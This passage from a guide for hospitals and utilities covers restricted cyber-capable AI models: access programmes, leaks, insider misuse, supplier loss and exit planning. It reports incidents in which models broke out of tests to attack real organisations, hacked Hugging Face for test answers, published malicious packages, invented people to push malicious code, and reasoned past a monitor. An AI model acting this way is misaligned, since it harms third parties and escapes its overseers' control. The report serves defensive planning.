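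No hospital or device maker appears to have announced membership, and there are no separate results for healthcare. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the public ledger listed 217 fixed flaws across all sectors by November. Members don't have to list repairs to their own products there. Hospitals outside the programme can receive warnings from members, which Anthropic has allowed since May. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* suggested that this could lead to more dialogue with healthcare.

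Health-ISAC has focused on the danger. *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a May bulletin it wrote with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, compared Mythos to Cobalt Strike, a tool for authorised attack simulations that criminals widely copied. The bulletin also projected that Chinese firms would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This largely came true with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, at the early end of that range. Scott Dresen, security chief of the Michigan health system Corewell Health, was already planning for attackers to get these abilities, and was spending money on recovering from attacks as well as preventing them.

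The American Hospital Association has taken less of a position. In its June notice about Executive Order 14409, it didn't say which hospitals should get restricted models or who should pay.

More detailed advice may come from the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit that writes standards. In August it formed a group of nearly 100 health system, insurance and industry leaders, which meets every two weeks and plans to publish guidance by the end of 2026. The group includes people from Baptist Health and Duke Health, and *8 health system leaders to craft frontier AI cybersecurity playbooks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also lists Johns Hopkins. The group is preparing a risk-assessment tool and two playbooks, one defensive and one offensive. A small hospital will probably get more from the defensive one, since it has no staff to stage attacks.

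### Rural hospitals and OpenAI's subsidies

The executive order named rural hospitals among the operators that CISA should help. But the AI access that CISA's acting director promised in June was for "our federal government-wide partners", according to IANS Research's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026). The federal government does not appear to have since set up a scheme to give rural hospitals access to a restricted model.

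CISA's June directive on patching does little for them either. It sets deadlines by risk, starting at three days for the most dangerous flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). It should bind the hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* reports that CISA only encourages other hospitals to prioritise flaws similarly. A rural hospital could sensibly copy the ranking, but it couldn't update a ward's pumps in three days without the maker's patch and enough spare pumps.

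OpenAI's subsidies are more promising, even though hospitals are missing from the September priority list. *OpenAI's growing healthcare footprint*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says health systems are included. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI invites critical-infrastructure operators and nonprofits to register, and most hospitals fall into at least one of those categories. Hospitals can therefore apply, but they may have to wait behind the groups OpenAI has promised to put first. No hospital appears to have publicly reported receiving any of the money.

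A hospital's ownership affects its other options. A county-owned hospital can join MS-ISAC, although the first group in MS-ISAC's pilot with OpenAI may not include any hospitals. The hospital could probably also get Daybreak Blue at the half-price government rate, which OpenAI's *Expanding AI access* links to defending public health, among other services. A private nonprofit hospital would have to rely on the subsidy, a security firm or one of the free cyber clinics that Google supports.

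All of them are short of time. A hospital that applies for the subsidy in December could spend much of the time before March negotiating a business associate agreement. Meanwhile, it can start with work that involves no patient information, such as checking firewall rules and matching its list of devices against known flaws.

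## Leaks, misuse, model errors and dependence on the supplier

A hospital or utility that gets help from a restricted model takes on new risks. Outsiders may gain access to the model, an approved user may misuse it, someone may steal the list of flaws it found, or the model may attack the wrong system. An operator that has come to rely on the model will also struggle if it loses access.

### The April leak

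A small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the same day Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing. The group, which used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models, reached Mythos through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a contractor's employee appears to have given them at least some help.

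Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group still had access as of 23 April. Anthropic would presumably have cut the group off if it had spotted them, so its monitoring probably missed them for about two weeks.

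Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and that the group described its motive as curiosity. This is reassuring only if the group told the truth. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the contractor's name was not public and that the full scope of the access remained unclear.

The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. Anthropic can end that kind of leak by closing an account or cutting off a contractor's connection, but thieves who copied the weights could run the model for as long as they liked.

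David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have got in, but this was a guess based on how easily a group of hobbyists had managed it.

### Whether each new member adds risk

Lindner argued that every organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely. To illustrate the effect, suppose the developer and its contractors together have a 5% chance of leaking access in a year, and each member independently has a small chance, p. With n members, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − p)ⁿ. All the probabilities are invented, but the member counts in the first two columns roughly match Glasswing's size in April and June.

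| Each member's chance of a leak in a year | 50 members | 200 members | 2,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 6% | 10% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 22% | 87% |
| 1% | 43% | 87% | Almost 100% |

Each new member raises the risk of a leak. To grow from 50 members to 200 without making a leak more likely, the developer has to cut each member's risk by about three quarters. But with 50 members at a 0.1% risk each, the developer and its contractors account for about half of the total risk. The April leak came from the developer or its contractors, so turning away a few utilities would not have prevented it.

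In practice the members' risks aren't independent. If fifty utilities use the same contractor, one careless employee there could expose all of their accounts. Members also differ in how much risk they add. A waterworks whose staff share one password could add more than ten large software companies.

Most small operators can benefit from the model without adding another account with direct access to it, for example through Anthropic's code-scanning product. The scan doesn't let the customer use the model for anything else, so someone who steals the customer's password gets the findings but not a tool for attacking others.

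A leak also does less damage as open-weight models catch up. Today, attackers would get almost as much help moving through a network from Kimi K3.1 Pro as from a stolen Mythos 5 account, though the stolen account might still give them more help writing exploits.

### Misuse by approved users and stolen findings

An approved tester could use the model to attack a former employer, or sell the flaws it finds. This misuse is hard to detect because writing exploits is part of the tester's job. The best warning sign is work on a system outside the agreed list, which is a good reason to keep that list precise and up to date.

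Most of the evidence about this danger is indirect. The April leak was partly an insider case, if the contractor's employee did help. In May, Google reported the first case it had seen of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google didn't name the model but said it didn't believe Mythos or its own Gemini had created the exploit, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. So the criminals probably didn't need a restricted model.

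A stolen list of the security flaws a model has found could be more useful to an attacker than the model itself, because the attacker wouldn't have to search for them. In June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the NSA, and the agency declined to comment, KIRO 7 reported. If Warner was right, the records of those tests would greatly help a foreign spy agency.

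Security companies and AI developers can lose data too. VentureBeat (2026) reports that a worm (a program that spreads by itself) compromised two OpenAI employees' devices the day after the company launched Daybreak. This is a reason for operators to limit the data they leave with a supplier, though it doesn't mean the attackers got any customer's findings.

The invented power company whose backlog grew for 26 weeks had 468 confirmed flaws waiting for a patch. If it keeps them all in one spreadsheet, one stolen password exposes the whole list. Dividing them equally among six systems with separate logins reduces that exposure to 78 flaws. The company can also add a fake flaw that points to a decoy machine. Nobody has a good reason to touch that machine, so any attempt to exploit the fake flaw suggests someone has stolen the list.

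Working exploits need more protection than descriptions of flaws. The company needs them to repeat the attack and check the patch after installing it, so it should keep them on an isolated machine and delete each one when the last device has passed its test. Blocking the most dangerous attack routes before the patch arrives also makes the list of flaws less valuable to a thief.

### Models that entered real systems

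From July to September 2026, four AI developers and a government testing institute disclosed that models had attacked real organisations or people during security tests.

| Who disclosed it | Models | How they got online | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype | Exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
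| Anthropic, 30 July and September | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early Opus 4.6 and a research model | A configuration mistake | Entered several organisations' systems |
| UK AISI, 4 August | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The testers allowed it | Targeted real people and organisations |
| Meta, 5 August | One unnamed model | A configuration mistake | Hacked another company |
| Google, 18 September | Gemini | The same problem as at other developers | Entered three companies' systems |

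OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment, whereas the incidents at Meta and Anthropic involved configuration errors, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI's models were taking a test of their ability to exploit flaws, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. OpenAI (2026) says its security team noticed the unusual activity and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

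Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in environments run with an outside testing company, Irregular, had left it on. When Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, it found a real company with the same name online and took login details and several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing the report. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and a small utility would be even less likely to notice one.

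Anthropic first mostly blamed the test set-up. The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic (2026) said it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. It now identified two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

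The company then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, which is a large improvement. The test was designed to provoke this behaviour, so 30% is not the chance that a model reviewing a hospital's firewall would attack someone. Anthropic is unsure how well the results apply to real systems.

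Google's model guessed a password in one case and used login details it found online in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time, once it recognised that the company was real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). One of Anthropic's models also stopped, but when Anthropic reran that incident from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. A model stopping once is therefore weak evidence that it will stop next time.

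The UK institute's test most closely resembles the work of an approved testing team, because the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards and given the models internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, which must have been in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

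In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

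### Working near pumps, breakers and patient devices

All these incidents happened in tests, not in ordinary customer use. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack anything, and says the classifiers on the public Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A utility that asks a public model to review its settings therefore faces much less risk than a team that uses a restricted model to attack its own controllers, because the team has told the model to break in and the developer has relaxed the safeguards to allow it.

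Suppose such a team at a water utility asks a model to restart a spare controller. The spare loses power halfway through. The model looks for another way to finish the task, finds an unrecorded maintenance connection, and reaches a live controller with the same name. It restarts that one, and a pump stops. Like this example, Anthropic's tests included an unreachable target, an unknown connection and a matching name. If stopping the pump bursts a pipe, the utility can't undo the damage from a backup, as it could with a deleted file. The same mistake at a hospital could affect an infusion pump delivering a drug to a patient.

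Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out precautions for outside testers, and a utility could adopt most of them:

- Before each test, check that the test area has no connection to anything except the model.
- Have the model try to escape from the test area under close supervision, and fix any weakness it finds.
- Confirm that the task is possible, because models look for other routes when a target is offline.
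- List the systems the model may touch, and phrase the limits as orders. "Do not access the internet" is better than "you have no internet access", which may be false.
- Watch the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes beyond the list.

These precautions were written for tests of unreleased models. In August, Anthropic said it was still developing a version of them for partners that use Mythos 5, which also ran without cyber safeguards.

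A utility can't fully disconnect a test that uses Mythos from the internet, because the model runs on servers elsewhere. It can put a gateway between the test area and the internet that allows traffic only to the developer's service. An open-weight model can run inside the test area with no outside connection, which is a safety advantage over a better model that needs one.

The utility should also base its alarms on the model's actions instead of its explanations. When Anthropic tried an automated monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. A rule that stops the test when any message goes to an unlisted address would avoid this error because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

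The model should have no password that lets it send commands to live equipment. Protection that doesn't depend on the network, such as a pressure-relief valve or a backup relay, limits the damage if the other safeguards fail. Anthropic has begun previewing a shared standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, but the first users are research laboratories and manufacturers. A hospital or power company shouldn't treat the preview as evidence that an agent is safe to connect to its equipment.

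Katie Moussouris of Luta Security asked what chance other organisations have of containing these models if their developers can't. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, quotes her as surprised that the developers weren't watching the tests in real time. Operators have an easier job in one respect, because they can refuse to run the most dangerous kind of test. A utility without the staff to watch such a test should leave it to the equipment's supplier or a specialist laboratory.

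A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that the gaps in testing could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure and called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Such rules would make developers' tests safer, but a utility would still have to secure the tests it runs itself.

### Losing the supplier

The export-control directive of 12 June took effect immediately, as The Free Press Journal reported, so operators had no time to prepare for losing Mythos 5. Operators can also lose access to a model for more ordinary reasons, such as a price rise, a technical failure or the supplier's decision to retire it.

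Anthropic's other models kept working, so the simplest fallback in June was a weaker model from the same company. That helped only customers who knew where they were using the suspended models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace indirect uses too, since a purchased tool may send requests to a model without showing its name. Some tools switch to the newest model automatically. A utility with such a tool could have been switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost access three days later.

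The law firm also warns against switching models without checking the rules first. A hospital's agreement on patient data may cover one developer but not another, and a power company may need to repeat its test cases before it relies on a replacement. Doing these checks in advance is far better than doing them during an attack. The firm recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced it, which would help a power company answer an auditor's questions.

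Using a second American developer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June. An OpenAI account would still have been useful then, because the request didn't take away a model that customers already relied on. Hiring two security firms offers less protection than it seems to if both use the same model for their services.

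Foreign operators waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5, so a foreign power company should have a fallback that doesn't depend on the US government.

### When the subsidy ends

OpenAI wants defenders to use up its $1 billion commitment by early March 2027. An operator that builds its routine around free credits will then have to pay or stop. A small trial can show what the work would cost at full price. At launch, Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

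Suppose a utility uses 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month, which would cost $3,000 at those prices. If the model produces 50 findings a month and an engineer who costs $75 an hour spends four hours checking each one, the checking costs $15,000. When the subsidy ends, the utility's monthly cost in this example rises by a fifth, from $15,000 to $18,000. Losing any free engineering help that came with the credits is a greater concern.

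Searching a program for old flaws is mostly a one-off job, so a utility could do its largest searches while the credits last. It will still have to pay to sort new patches and investigate alerts after the credits run out, so it should include those costs in its normal budget from the start. It shouldn't use up credits just because they are about to expire, since unchecked findings would help only someone who stole them.

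### Open-weight models as a fallback

An operator can keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer or government can switch it off. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company's team used its own open-source models to contain the intrusion and work out what had happened.

A hospital would find this harder than an AI company like Hugging Face would. It would need suitable computers, someone to maintain them, and a plan for updating the model. It would also have to set up its own safeguards and monitoring, because no developer would be checking for misuse. An open model's lag behind the best closed models matters less for reading logs or comparing firewall rules than for writing exploits.

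The best open-weight models are Chinese, and two committees of the US House of Representatives have investigated American companies' use of them since April. The committees' Republican chairs acknowledged that companies choose these models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). But in an earlier letter, they cited warnings that Chinese technology could give China "persistent access to critical infrastructure systems" (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

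Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested that the government could bar its own agencies and the companies that serve it from using Chinese models. He thought a complete ban was impossible, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot.

The fear of persistent access applies mainly to Chinese online services and to agents connected to live networks. A downloaded model on an isolated machine can't send anything to its maker. It could still contain hidden behaviour, such as overlooking a certain kind of flaw, so an engineer should check its advice. The chairs' concern is reasonable for a model that controls a substation, but much less so for one that reads old logs on a disconnected computer.

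A US utility should nevertheless avoid building its routine work around a Chinese model that it might have to remove. A utility with federal contracts, for example to supply a military base, should check their terms before installing such a model. An American open-weight model would avoid the political risk but might be less capable. The House committees are also examining whether the US has an adequate strategy for open models. An aide told CNBC that defenders shouldn't have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones.

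### An exit plan

A careful operator decides how it would do each job without the model before it starts to rely on it.

| Job | If the model disappears | What to keep ready |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting new patches | Use a weaker public model, or the supplier's ratings | A current list of devices, and test cases with known answers |
| Confirming a flaw | Ask the supplier or a security firm to do it | The test copy, and written steps for repeating the attack |
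| Investigating a break-in | Call an incident-response firm, or use an open-weight model | Logs on the operator's own systems, and a signed contract |
| Running pumps, breakers or wards | Carry on as normal | Staff who can work by hand |

Operators should never connect a restricted model so closely to a service that losing the model would stop the water or delay a patient's treatment.

The operator should keep its findings, settings and reports in ordinary files that another tool can read, and make sure it can export them from any product it buys. Its contract with a security firm should specify which model the firm uses, what it would use instead, and whether the price changes when a subsidy ends.

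The operator should also rehearse losing the model. Once or twice a year, it can switch the model off for a day without warning the security team, and give the team a practice break-in to investigate. The exercise will show which tools were using the model without anyone knowing, and whether the staff can still do the work without it. A utility with two employees can do a shorter version by phoning its security firm and asking what would happen if the firm lost its model that afternoon.
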